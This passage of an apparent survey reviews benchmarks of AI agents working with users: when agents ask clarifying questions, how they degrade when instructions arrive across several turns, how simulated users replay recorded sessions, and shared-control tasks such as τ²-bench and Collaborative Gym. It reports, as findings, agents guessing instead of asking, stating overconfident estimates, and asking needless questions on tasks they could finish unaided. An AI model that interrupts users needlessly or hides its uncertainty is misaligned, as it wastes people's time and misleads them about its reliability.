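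They trained on 120 tasks of one kind and tested on 30 others. Precision, recall and pass@3 all improved, even though the reward didn't depend on passing the task. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned something more general than which database terms tend to be unclear. The improvement across task types was smaller, and 30 tasks is a small test set.

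The program around the model also has a large effect. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%. Both have a built-in tool for asking the user, but some of these programs discourage questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code. The researchers then added another tool for asking and detailed instructions on when to use it. With the best versions of these additions, Codex passed 53% of the tasks and Claude Code 15%.

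The two agents responded to different wording. Codex improved most when told that it must ask questions and would fail if it didn't, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. This had little effect on Claude Code, which asked more when the researchers removed its permission to infer answers from existing code. Removing that permission would be a nuisance in ordinary work, where existing code often contains the answer.

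Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error are about four points, so the order of these three is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0%. These scores appear to be pass@3. The paper's finding that no leading model gets past a fraction of its full-information performance is out of date.

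The leaderboard doesn't give the new models' scores with full information, so it's harder to say how much of the gap remains. It also lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3%, while the paper reports 24%, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. All the models on the leaderboard receive a prompt saying that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't resolve something. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones.

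An agent can also fail often and still have a pass@3 of 80%. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent that succeeded in 42% of its runs would succeed at least once in three attempts about 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, it could reach that 42% by finding each of four blockers about 80% of the time. A user who ran the agent only once on a task would see it miss something more often than not.

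### When a question is worth the interruption

HiL-Bench contains only gaps that the agent can't guess its way past, so it should always ask about them. In everyday work, a guess is often right. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L the time lost if it is, and c the time that a question costs. Guessing loses p × L on average, while asking costs c every time. The agent should therefore ask when

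p × L > c.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a guess will lead to 40 minutes of rework. The expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes, so the agent should ask if the question takes five minutes of the user's time. With these times, asking is worthwhile whenever the risk of a wrong guess is above 5/40, or 12.5%. If the rework would take only ten minutes, the expected loss is three minutes and the agent should guess.

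Pu and colleagues also describe the ideal agent as one that asks when the expected value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of asking. They list three drawbacks: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust if it asks too often. They leave quantifying these to later work.

The rule assumes that the agent knows p. An overconfident agent that puts the risk at 5% when it is really 30% expects to lose only two minutes, so it doesn't ask. The rule also assumes that the user can answer. If there is only a 40% chance that the reply settles the matter, the question saves 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 minutes on average, less than the five it takes.

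Both sides of the formula must also be in the same units. Forty minutes of overnight rework by an agent may take almost none of the person's time beyond checking the result again, so it shouldn't count the same as forty minutes of rework by the person. Some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong person, can't be repaired by any amount of rework, and some go unnoticed until they have caused further harm. The rule also treats each question separately, although one answer may make the next question unnecessary.

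Agents can ask fewer questions when they know the user is busy. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the altered MCP-Atlas tasks 300 times under each of several descriptions of the user. The agent asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as sitting with it and waiting to help, and 124 when the prompt described a very busy executive. It met 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints (intermediate goals) with the waiting user and 56.0% with the executive. Each of the 142 extra questions therefore gained about a fifth of a task's checkpoints on average. If a reply takes the user one minute, that gain would be worth the time for most tasks that take an hour, but not for tasks that take three minutes.

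### Noticing a gap and asking a useful question

An agent has to notice that something is missing, ask a question that brings out the answer, and use the answer. Tests of web search have separated the first two abilities most clearly.

*INTERACTCOMP* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 210 questions that each describe an obscure target using only features it shares with something better known. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile while the other side tries to intercept it. This sounds like baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport in which players hit a puck with a long rod. The agent can search the web and question a simulated user, who replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

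The best of 17 models, GPT-5, got 13.7% right. When given the distinguishing details, it got 67.9%, and OpenAI's o3 got 71.5%. These are 2025 models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ability, but the experiments on asking are still informative. Allowing GPT-5 up to 20 rounds instead of five increased its average number of questions only from 1.1 to 1.9. When the researchers made it ask at least eight questions before answering, its accuracy on a sample of 50 tasks rose from 20% to 40%. It could ask useful questions but usually stopped too soon. The models were also badly overconfident. GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 69 percentage points.

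Asking more questions didn't help every model. GPT-4o-mini used 74% of its rounds for questions but got only 7% right, and it did worse when forced to ask. The yes-or-no format may partly explain this, because a real user could describe the sport, while here the agent has to think of a puck before it can ask whether there is one.

*DiscoBench*, by contrast, has a user who gives a clue in words. Tao, Deng and colleagues built it in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) from 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several steps to answer. Each has one to three ambiguous steps. For example, a description may fit several people or products, or "best" may depend on which ranking the user has in mind. The other steps are clear, so the researchers can also count the agent's unnecessary questions.

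The best model in the normal setting, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.4% when the researchers removed the ambiguity. Qwen3.6-Max mostly failed to ask when it should have. It asked only 0.07 questions per task, but when it did ask, it completed the step 89.5% of the time. MiniMax-M2.7 more often failed to get or use a helpful answer. It asked nearly nine times as often as Qwen but completed the step after asking only 60.7% of the time.

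Reminding models in the prompt that the request might be ambiguous improved their detection of ambiguity more than their final answers. Averaged over ten models, the F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while the share of correct final answers rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 12 points, but Claude Opus 4.7 asked more questions and did slightly worse.

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at the ambiguous steps. Agents that searched and then asked the user passed 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed immediately and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. The agents chose their own approach, so harder steps may have led to more searching, which would make searching look less useful than it is. This probably doesn't explain the advantage of asking, which was large and appeared in every model. Further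 searching can't reveal which of several matching products the user had in mind.

In coding tasks, tests show whether the agent eventually understood the request. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) is a version of SWE-bench Verified with details missing from the bug reports. It assesses three steps separately: detecting that the report is incomplete, asking targeted questions, and using the answers to fix the code. Interaction improved performance on the incomplete reports by up to 74% compared with working alone.

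In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) use much smaller programming problems, so that an agent's trouble with a large body of code doesn't hide its skill at asking. They altered each of 750 problems in three ways, by leaving out the goal, leaving out technical requirements, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A script supplies the user's replies. GPT-5-Coder identified 66% of the missing requirements in its first reply and recovered 95% over the whole conversation. It recovered each requirement by turn 1.5 on average, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed until turn 2.4.

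The average number of turns measures timing, which Ask-F1 does not, but it covers only the requirements that the agent recovers. An agent that finds one requirement in its first turn and misses four others still has a perfect average of 1. Li and colleagues therefore also combine the number of turns with the share of requirements recovered.

A well-timed question helps only if the user can answer it and the answer affects the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies both conditions in software work, measuring how much different types of information affect success and using the results to train models to ask. Agents can also mishandle a good answer. Chen and colleagues describe agents that got the right information from the user but then forgot a requirement from the original request, or that asked several questions at once and matched the replies to the wrong questions.

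### Planted gaps and sensible defaults

Designers of these tests create the gaps themselves, and users may leave different ones. To check this, Li and colleagues had two experts rate the naturalness of 50 altered problems and of real questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. The experts did not know which were which. On a five-point scale, the altered problems averaged 4.12 and the real ones 4.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. HiL-Bench tasks go through five or six rounds of human review, partly to make sure they read like genuine requests.

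These checks are good evidence that the individual gaps are believable, but they don't establish how common such gaps are. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so an agent that assumes something is missing is always right. The same habit would be tiresome in a job where most requests are complete. The simulated user also always knows the exact answer, which real users often don't.

A stronger objection is that a good assistant often shouldn't ask. People leave out details because they don't care about them or trust the other person to choose sensibly. HiL-Bench excludes these cases by rejecting blockers that have a standard answer. Its scores therefore show whether agents recognise that they need help, but give little evidence of whether they can tell an important gap from a trivial one.

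The altered tasks from Pu and colleagues are better suited to that question because they include the benign kind. Of the 100 based on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, 35 are benign, 34 divergent and 31 outcome-critical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the 100 without a user. With a user, it asked in only 11% of runs and solved no more tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 69% without a user, but with one it asked in 81% of runs and solved 91%.

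Sonnet's guesses were good enough for most of these tasks, which supports the case for sensible defaults. But GPT-5.2 overtook it by asking, so some of the missing information that Sonnet didn't ask about mattered. GPT-5.2 also asked too often. Only 65 of the 100 tasks were outcome-critical or divergent, so at least 16% of its runs must have included a question on a task that agents had reliably completed without one. Whether solving 12 more tasks justifies those interruptions depends on quantities in the rule above that Pu and colleagues didn't measure.

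An agent can also choose a default, tell the user what it has assumed and carry on. The user spends a few seconds reading the assumption, and this works well when the assumption is easy to reverse, such as a date format or the colour of a chart. HiL-Bench and AppWorld-UL give no credit for this approach if the assumption is wrong, because the user can't correct the agent once work has begun.

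## Whether an agent adapts to corrections and new requirements

In everyday work, users can correct an agent along the way, so an agent that rarely asks questions could still serve them well if it made good use of what they told it later. A simple way to test this is to have the user supply every missing detail unprompted, one message at a time, and check whether the result is as good as when the agent gets the full instructions at the start.

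### One instruction spread over several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 instructions from existing solo benchmarks into short pieces. In one instruction, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user gives the hourly rate, the target of 60 and the melting rate in separate later messages.

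Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has been given the rate and the target, but not the melting, may answer three hours. It then has to abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

A language model did most of the splitting. The first piece always states the goal, and the others make sense in any order. To check that no information was lost, the researchers joined the pieces into a bulleted list, once in order and once shuffled, and ran each version ten times. They discarded an instruction if either list scored below 80% of the original's score, and reviewed the rest by hand.

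Another language model plays the user. In each message it reveals at most one piece, choosing the one that best fits what the tested model has just written. The tested model isn't told that more pieces are coming. The conversation ends when the tested model answers correctly or no pieces are left. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the tested model can therefore make several attempts instead of the one it gets with the full instruction, which should make the split version easier.

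Even so, every model did worse on every task. Scores were an average of 39% lower than with the full instruction. GPT-4.1's success rate dropped from 96.6% to 72.6% when writing Python functions and from 93.0% to 46.0% when writing database queries. With the bulleted list, the models kept 95% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment, two messages were enough to lower scores.

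Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, the two models tested did about as well as when they got the whole document at once, because they could translate the new sentences without changing the earlier ones. Performance seems to drop when a late detail changes the whole answer.

### Lower ability and lower consistency

A lower average score could reflect lost ability or inconsistency, so Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each setting. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores, which is close to its best result. They define its unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th, which is roughly the gap between a good run and a bad one. They average both numbers over all instructions.

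Their worked example has ten instructions and a model whose average falls from 90% to 60% when the user splits them up:

| Setting | What happens over ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | Solves nine instructions every time, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Split, less able | Solves six every time, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Split, less consistent | Solves nine in six or seven runs each, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

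The real models mostly resembled the last row. Their aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability rose by 112%. On a typical split instruction, a good run scored about 50 points higher than a bad one.

The small fall in aptitude is less reassuring than it looks, because aptitude, like pass@k, shows only that a model can sometimes get the right answer. On a pass-or-fail task run ten times, two successes are enough to bring the 90th percentile to 100, and two failures are enough to bring the 10th percentile to 0. A model that goes from ten successes to eight therefore gets the same aptitude and unreliability as one that goes from ten to two.

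The conversations suggest that models go wrong partly because they often give a complete answer too early, guessing the missing details, and later build on that answer even when new information contradicts it. They also rely more on the first and last messages than on those in between. Making the models' wording less random hardly helped. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it scored with the full instruction. Laban and colleagues advise users, when a conversation goes badly, to ask the model for a summary of their requests and paste it into a new conversation. This may save the task, but it adds to the user's work.

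### What newer models do better

Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page provides the code for the experiment. Laban's team reran the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

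*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested old and new models under the same conditions in September. When the user split the instructions, GPT-4o, one of the original 15, lost 19.3 points out of 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. These losses are in points, so they can't be compared directly with the 33% and 39%, but they also suggest a moderate improvement. Grok scored highest with full instructions but still lost more than Luna, so a higher score didn't guarantee a smaller loss.

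The researchers also tested whether models are misled by their own earlier replies. They replaced all of a model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged", sent the user's recorded messages again and let the model write a new final answer. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but many individual results changed. On pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded and 15% of the successful ones failed, though some would have changed on any second attempt. The edit raised scores by 22 points on tasks that involve calling software functions and lowered them by 13 on programming, probably because a model's earlier code is often worth keeping.

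Training may be a better remedy. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance in the models tested, although the smallest model became worse at handling full instructions. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from training, so developers can correct it.

In all of these tests, the user reveals more information but never changes their mind. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also tests users who revise an earlier request or switch to a different task. For example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York might reveal that they are vegan, revise the location to Brooklyn, or switch to booking a table. Each conversation ends with a problem from an existing benchmark, and a language model invents earlier requests that could have led to it. The benchmark's answer key can then be used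 to grade the final answer.

On school maths problems, GPT-5.5 did almost as well when the user revealed or revised details, but not when the user switched tasks:

| What the user does | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|
| States everything at once | 99.0% |
| Reveals two details later | 96.0% |
| Revises two details | 97.0% |
| Switches task twice | 87.5% |
| Does all of these | 80.5% |

In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4.1 had dropped from 91.7% to 70.7% on similar problems. The results differ partly because Laban and colleagues split each instruction into as many pieces as they could, while Tack and colleagues held back only two details. Late details could still sharply lower success rates on other tasks, such as web-search questions, where GPT-5.5's rate fell from 65% to 46%.

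The software results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 fell from 86% to 80% when the user did everything in the table, a difference of three tasks out of 50. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero, largely because it used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn. That counts as failure under the test's rules, but a user who let it continue might have got a working program.

Tack and colleagues also tried restating the user's current request in full at every turn. On database questions where the user switched tasks, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model was given only the final request. Much of the loss therefore came from the model failing to keep track of the current request. The rest may have come from old material still in the conversation.

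### Why a recording cannot simply be played back

The users in these experiments mostly reveal facts that are true whatever the model does. Real users also react to the agent's work. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who objects because a coding agent committed a change (saved it to the project's history) too early. If the user's recorded messages are replayed to a new agent that waits for approval, the complaint no longer makes sense. The new agent may also make a mistake that the old one didn't, and the recording contains no reply to it.

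Researchers therefore need a replay in which a simulated user adapts the original person's replies to what the new agent does. The simulated user will send messages at the wrong time if it follows the recording too closely, but if it departs too far from the recording, it may request different software, and the final results will no longer be comparable.

### SWE-Together: from recordings to tasks

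To build the coding benchmark SWE-Together (June 2026), Wu and colleagues at Meta started with 11,260 recorded sessions from four public sources, the largest of which was SWE-chat. They reduced these to 109 tasks in three steps:

1. **Fixed rules.** They kept sessions that had several user messages, changes to the code and an identifiable public project. They dropped those in which the person had written most of the final code.
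2. **Screening by a language model.** The model rejected sessions whose main result depended on something outside the code, such as private passwords or a live service.
3. **Reconstruction.** An agent restored the original project in an isolated environment, wrote tests and prepared instructions for the simulated user. It also rejected sessions that it found unsuitable on closer inspection.

The simulator's instructions include what the original user wanted (the intent) and what prompted each of their later messages (the trigger). Suppose the original user complained that a new search box failed to find names typed without capitals. The intent is a search that ignores capitals, and the trigger is an agent presenting a search that doesn't. If a new agent's first version ignores capitals, the simulated user has no reason to complain.

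After each of the agent's turns, the simulator gets a summary of what the agent did and chooses one action. It can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, ask the agent to check something outside the code, or stay silent. By default, it stays silent, and the agent receives a neutral message telling it to continue.

To grade the code, a language model first writes a rubric for each task. The rubric lists goals with weights that add up to 1. The model writes it before seeing any tested agent's work, so it can't tailor the goals to a particular solution. The goals describe what the software should do, which lets agents solve the problem in different ways. A judge then marks each goal as met or not met. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an agent that meets only the first two goals scores 0.8 and fails, because the pass mark is 0.85.

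The rubrics have faults. Wu and colleagues were able to extract the code from the original sessions in 93 tasks, and only 78% of it passed when they graded it. About 35% of the goals it missed were about the process, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing, which can't be judged from finished code. An agent's success rate is therefore better compared with 78% than with 100%.

### Counting corrections

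Wu and colleagues label each of the simulated user's messages by what it does. A correction, or corrective turn, says that the work is wrong, incomplete or off course. A nudge only hints at this, for example by asking whether the agent is sure. The score for a run is

corrections + 0.2 × nudges.

Suppose the user tells the agent that an exported file is missing its last row, asks whether the agent is sure about empty files, and remarks that the dates look odd. The user then requests a progress bar and approves the result. The missing row is a correction and the next two comments are nudges, so the score is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4. The progress bar request doesn't count, because an agent isn't at fault when a user thinks of something new.

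Seven models attempted every task twice, using the same surrounding program:

| Model | Success rate | Passed both runs | Correction score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
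| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

The correlation between success rate and correction score is −0.92, where −1 would mean that all the points lie on a downward-sloping straight line. Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less correction from their users.

SWE-Together's leaderboard now includes newer models. Kim and colleagues compare five of them, which the leaderboard ranks in this order: Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Readers can't tell from the ranks whether the correlation still holds.

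### How much the correlation can support

The correlation in the table is based on only seven models and depends heavily on the weakest, MiniMax-2.7. Without that model, it weakens to about −0.81. Among the models ranked second to fifth, those with higher success rates needed slightly more correction. A standard 95% confidence interval for all seven models runs from about −0.55 to −0.99. Even this wide interval assumes the models are independent, but two are versions of Claude and two are versions of GLM.

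Some correlation between corrections and failed tasks is also built into the test, because the simulated user makes corrections when the work is wrong, and agents that do more wrong work will usually fail more tasks. The correlation is good evidence that the simulator detects poor work. It is weaker evidence about people's time, because every correction counts the same. A user might spot a missing button at once but need an hour to trace a subtle calculation error, and each would add 1 to the score.

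The filtering may exclude the worst cases from the test. Fewer than 1% of the sessions were kept, and the rules removed those in which the person wrote most of the final code. Some of those people may have taken over because the agent was doing badly and correcting it was too much trouble.

An agent's correction score could also be low because the simulated user said less. Wu and colleagues tested for this with Intent Coverage, which combines how many of the original requests the simulated user made with how well it kept to the original scope. Six models scored between 0.70 and 0.72, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.68. The simulated user therefore made roughly the same requests of every agent, so a user saying less is unlikely to explain the ranking alone. But Intent Coverage mostly tracks requests, and a simulated user could make all of them and still overlook an agent's mistakes.

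Kim and colleagues found evidence that SWE-Together's simulator design overlooks agents' mistakes. They replayed sessions with it, and in 96.1% of the replays the simulator let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. When an agent departed from the recorded session, the simulator often had no suitable message and accepted the work. An agent that makes new mistakes could therefore get a better correction score than one that repeats the mistakes in the recording.

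The simulated user also can't interrupt an agent during a turn or edit the files. A real user might stop an agent after two minutes on the wrong approach, but the simulator has to wait for it to finish. In *SWE-Touch*, a 2026 benchmark in which the simulated user does edit the code, agents' scores fell by up to 16.5 points because of the edits rather than the messages that came with them.

### SWE-WhatIf: replaying the reasons for a message

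Kim and colleagues tried to make replays more flexible by recording why a user wrote each message. Their simulator works from a list of intents, each with criteria for satisfying it. For example, the intent might be to fix a bug, with the criterion that the agent doesn't simply skip the failing test. An intent can also have conditions, so that the simulated user asks for a test only after the agent has built the feature. After each turn, a language model judges which criteria and conditions the agent has met, updates the list and writes a reply in the original user's style.

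The score for a replay combines success with the user's effort:

share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

Both counts leave out the opening request. If the real user sent five further messages, an agent that meets 80% of the goals after three messages scores 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2, and one that needs seven messages to do so scores 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6. Unlike SWE-Together's correction score, this formula counts every message, including new requests and approvals.

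Kim and colleagues used 89 sessions, 65 of them from SWE-Together, to test whether the simulator adapts. They identified the actions that each real user had objected to, then replayed the session with one agent told to avoid those actions and another told to repeat them. With a good simulator, the agent told to avoid them should do better. With SWE-WhatIf, that agent won 52 times, lost 23 and tied 14. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate was 66.3%, above the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.001).

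With SWE-Together's simulator, the careful agent won 55.6% of the time, which could easily be due to chance. It won 50.6% with the simulator from *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that reveals requirements over several turns but doesn't start from recordings. Kim and colleagues compared each simulator with chance but not with the other simulators, so the advantage over SWE-Together is less certain than the individual results suggest. No one knows what win rate the real users would have produced.

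SWE-WhatIf's simulator makes a different mistake. In 52.2% of replays, it asked for extra work the real user never wanted, such as another round of checks. These extra requests make an agent look worse, whereas a passive user makes it look less demanding than it is.

The choice of simulator may also affect how agents rank. Kim and colleagues replayed 58 tasks with the same five newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 came first again, but Kimi K3, second on SWE-Together's leaderboard, came last. Their ranking was closer than SWE-Together's to Agent Arena's, which is based on real users' sessions. With only five models, though, the difference in agreement amounts to the order of one pair.

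The best model also depended on how the user worked. GPT-6 Sol came first on the 26 tasks with detailed opening requests, while Opus 5.5 came first on the 32 with brief ones. GPT-6 Sol also came first on tasks where no request depended on something that happened during the work, but fourth on the others. These rankings are tentative because each model attempted each task only once. But they suggest that the agent that scores best on a benchmark with complete instructions may not be the best one for a user who works out the details along the way.

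Kim and colleagues also let 16 people replay their own sessions. The participants first predicted how three agents would rank, then read replays of up to three turns each without knowing which agent was which. Afterwards, 14 changed their rankings and 10 chose a different agent as the best. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model would have been good enough for their session.

Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if participants' predictions were unrelated to their later judgments, about 13 of the 16 would change their ranking, close to the 14 who did, and about 11 would change their first choice. The study therefore suggests that participants were poor at predicting which replay they would prefer, but it doesn't show whether the replays led them to better choices. To find that out, researchers would have to follow participants as they worked with the agents they picked.

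## Tasks that the user and the agent must carry out together

In most of the tests described so far, the user talks and the agent does the work, but some tasks require both to act. Suppose a customer contacts a phone company because mobile data has stopped working on a trip abroad. The company's support agent can look up the account and allow roaming on the line, but only the customer can read the phone's screen, change its settings or restart it. The agent has to give instructions that the customer can follow, find out what the customer did, and recover if the customer changed the wrong setting. Researchers call this shared control, or dual control, because the user and the agent can each change the state of the task.

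### Two sets of tools

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) included tasks of this kind in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It keeps the shop and airline tasks, where only the agent has tools, and adds tasks for a phone company. In these, the agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 for a simulated phone. Half of the customer's tools check the phone's state, for example by reading the status bar, and the other half change it.

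A program assembles the tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with code that causes it, the tool calls that fix it, and a check that the fix worked. For example, the program turns on airplane mode, the customer has to turn it off, and the check is whether the phone has service. The program combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks, and the researchers selected 114 of them. Restoring service takes 2.3 actions on average, while getting picture messages to work takes six. The agent passes if the checks succeed at the end.

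Barres and colleagues describe the setting as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. A decision process is a series of choices that change the situation, with a reward that depends on the result. In a Markov process, what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. The process is partially observable because neither the user nor the agent sees the whole state, and decentralized because each chooses its own actions based on what it has seen.

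In τ²-bench, the state consists of the company's records, the phone's settings and the history of the conversation. At each turn, either the user or the agent calls one of its own tools or sends a message. Only the party that calls a tool sees the result, so the other learns of it only through a message. The two share a single reward between 0 and 1.

The agent therefore has to work out the state of the phone from the customer's reports. The customer's airplane mode tool reverses the current setting, so if the agent tells the customer to use it without first asking what the screen shows, the customer may turn airplane mode on and create a new fault.

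### The cost of guiding someone

Barres and colleagues also ran the phone tasks in a solo version to measure how much harder they are when the agent has to guide a customer. In the solo version, the agent controlled both sets of tools and received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success. GPT-4.1 solved about 52% of the tasks alone but only 34% when it had to guide the customer, a drop of 18 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped 25 points, from about 67% to 42%.

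Having to give instructions accounts for only part of the drop. In the solo version, the agent also gets a written summary, so it doesn't have to find out what is wrong, and there is no simulated customer to make mistakes. Annotators read 50 of the phone conversations and found three (6%) in which the customer's mistakes made the task impossible. Mistakes at that rate could explain about six points of the drop, so most of it probably has other causes.

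The researchers also tried giving the agent the full list of correct tool calls, so that it only had to get the customer to do their share. Both models, especially o4-mini, did better than in the ordinary interactive version, so diagnosing the fault was part of the difficulty too. Long repairs were hard even without a customer. On tasks that needed more than seven actions, success in the interactive version fell close to zero, and the advantage of working solo shrank from 30–40 points to less than 20.

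τ²-bench is a weaker test of whether agents can recover from a customer's mistakes. To keep the simulated customer reliable, the researchers gave it tools with simple output and had it use them only when the agent asked. This worked, since annotators found customer errors in 16% of the phone conversations, compared with 40% for the shop and 47% for the airline. But a customer who nearly always follows instructions correctly gives the agent few misunderstandings to sort out.

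The best models have since closed the gap on these tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models, lists the top three at 98.8% to 99.1% in the interactive version. A solo score can't exceed 100%, so having to guide the customer lowers these models' scores by at most about one point. Sierra's repairs to the phone tasks may explain a little of the improvement.

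The test no longer separates the best models, because a model that scores 99.1% fails about one task in 114. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with τ³-Bench Banking in its overall index to "better separate frontier models". In the banking test, the agent has to search a large collection of documents, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean it has trouble guiding a customer.

### Practising with copies of oneself

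A high score on τ²-bench shows that an agent can work with a particular language model playing the customer. Research on cooperative games suggests that such a result may not extend to people.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in a pot, and score points for each soup they serve. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, generally did better with people.

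Copies of an agent that learn together can settle on habits that a newcomer doesn't share. For example, two cooks may learn to walk round the counter in the same direction. They never collide with each other, but a person who walks the other way gets stuck because the agent has never had to step aside. Testing the agent with its copy wouldn't reveal this problem.

The danger is smaller in τ²-bench, because the agent and the simulated customer didn't train together on the phone tasks. But GPT-4.1 played the customer for every agent in the 2025 experiments, and it may understand another model's instructions more easily than a person would. Barres and colleagues also varied the customer's character. Agents did better with a 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. They did no better with a customer who had no assigned character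 than with the librarian. The customer's written role can therefore affect an agent's score even when the same model plays every role.

### Working on the same document

On a support call, the agent and the customer control different things. Colleagues who write a report together can both edit the same page, so they also have to decide who does what and when. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) studies this with three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. The user and the agent share a text editor and, for the data task, a notebook that runs code. Some things are private, such as the agent's search window in the trip-planning task.

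Either party can act or send a message at any time. The system notifies both when shared work changes or after a long period without activity, and notifies the recipient when a message arrives. At each notification, the most successful version of the agent first decides whether to work on the task, send a message or do nothing, then works out the details. If it decides to do nothing, it signals that it is waiting for the user.

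Shao and colleagues compared this agent with one that worked alone from the initial request. A language model with extra knowledge of what was wanted played the user, and each run had a limit of 30 steps. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Task | Finished, alone | Finished, with user | Quality if finished, alone | Quality if finished, with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | 87% | 74% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
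| Related-work section | 96% | 97% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Data analysis | 99% | 89% | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Working with the user improved the finished results, but the pair ran out of steps more often on two of the tasks. Whether collaboration helped therefore depends on how much an unfinished task matters. If unfinished work counts as zero, collaboration slightly lowers the average score for travel plans, from 0.52 to 0.49, and for data analysis, from 0.40 to 0.39. It still raises the average for related-work sections, from 0.56 to 0.64.

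People got more out of the same agent than a machine partner did. In 150 sessions with 99 participants, every human-agent pair completed its task, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the participants' own efforts to finish. Testing with a machine partner can therefore make an agent look worse as well as better. Users preferred the joint result to the solo agent's in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. However, they were judging work they had helped to produce, and the solo agent never learned the preferences they revealed while working. The comparison also leaves out the time users spent on the joint result.

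Participants shared control of the work with the agent, and between 21% and 32% of their actions changed it directly. The rest were messages or signals to the agent. The share of direct changes was highest for related-work sections, where users often had firm views about how to organise the papers and had to direct the agent step by step. They rated that collaboration 3.06 out of 5, compared with 4.06 for data analysis, where the agent did most of the coding and users mainly suggested further questions.

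To measure who was leading, Shao and colleagues counted the messages that directed the work or settled a shared understanding. If the agent sent a fraction p of these messages, the balance of initiative is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

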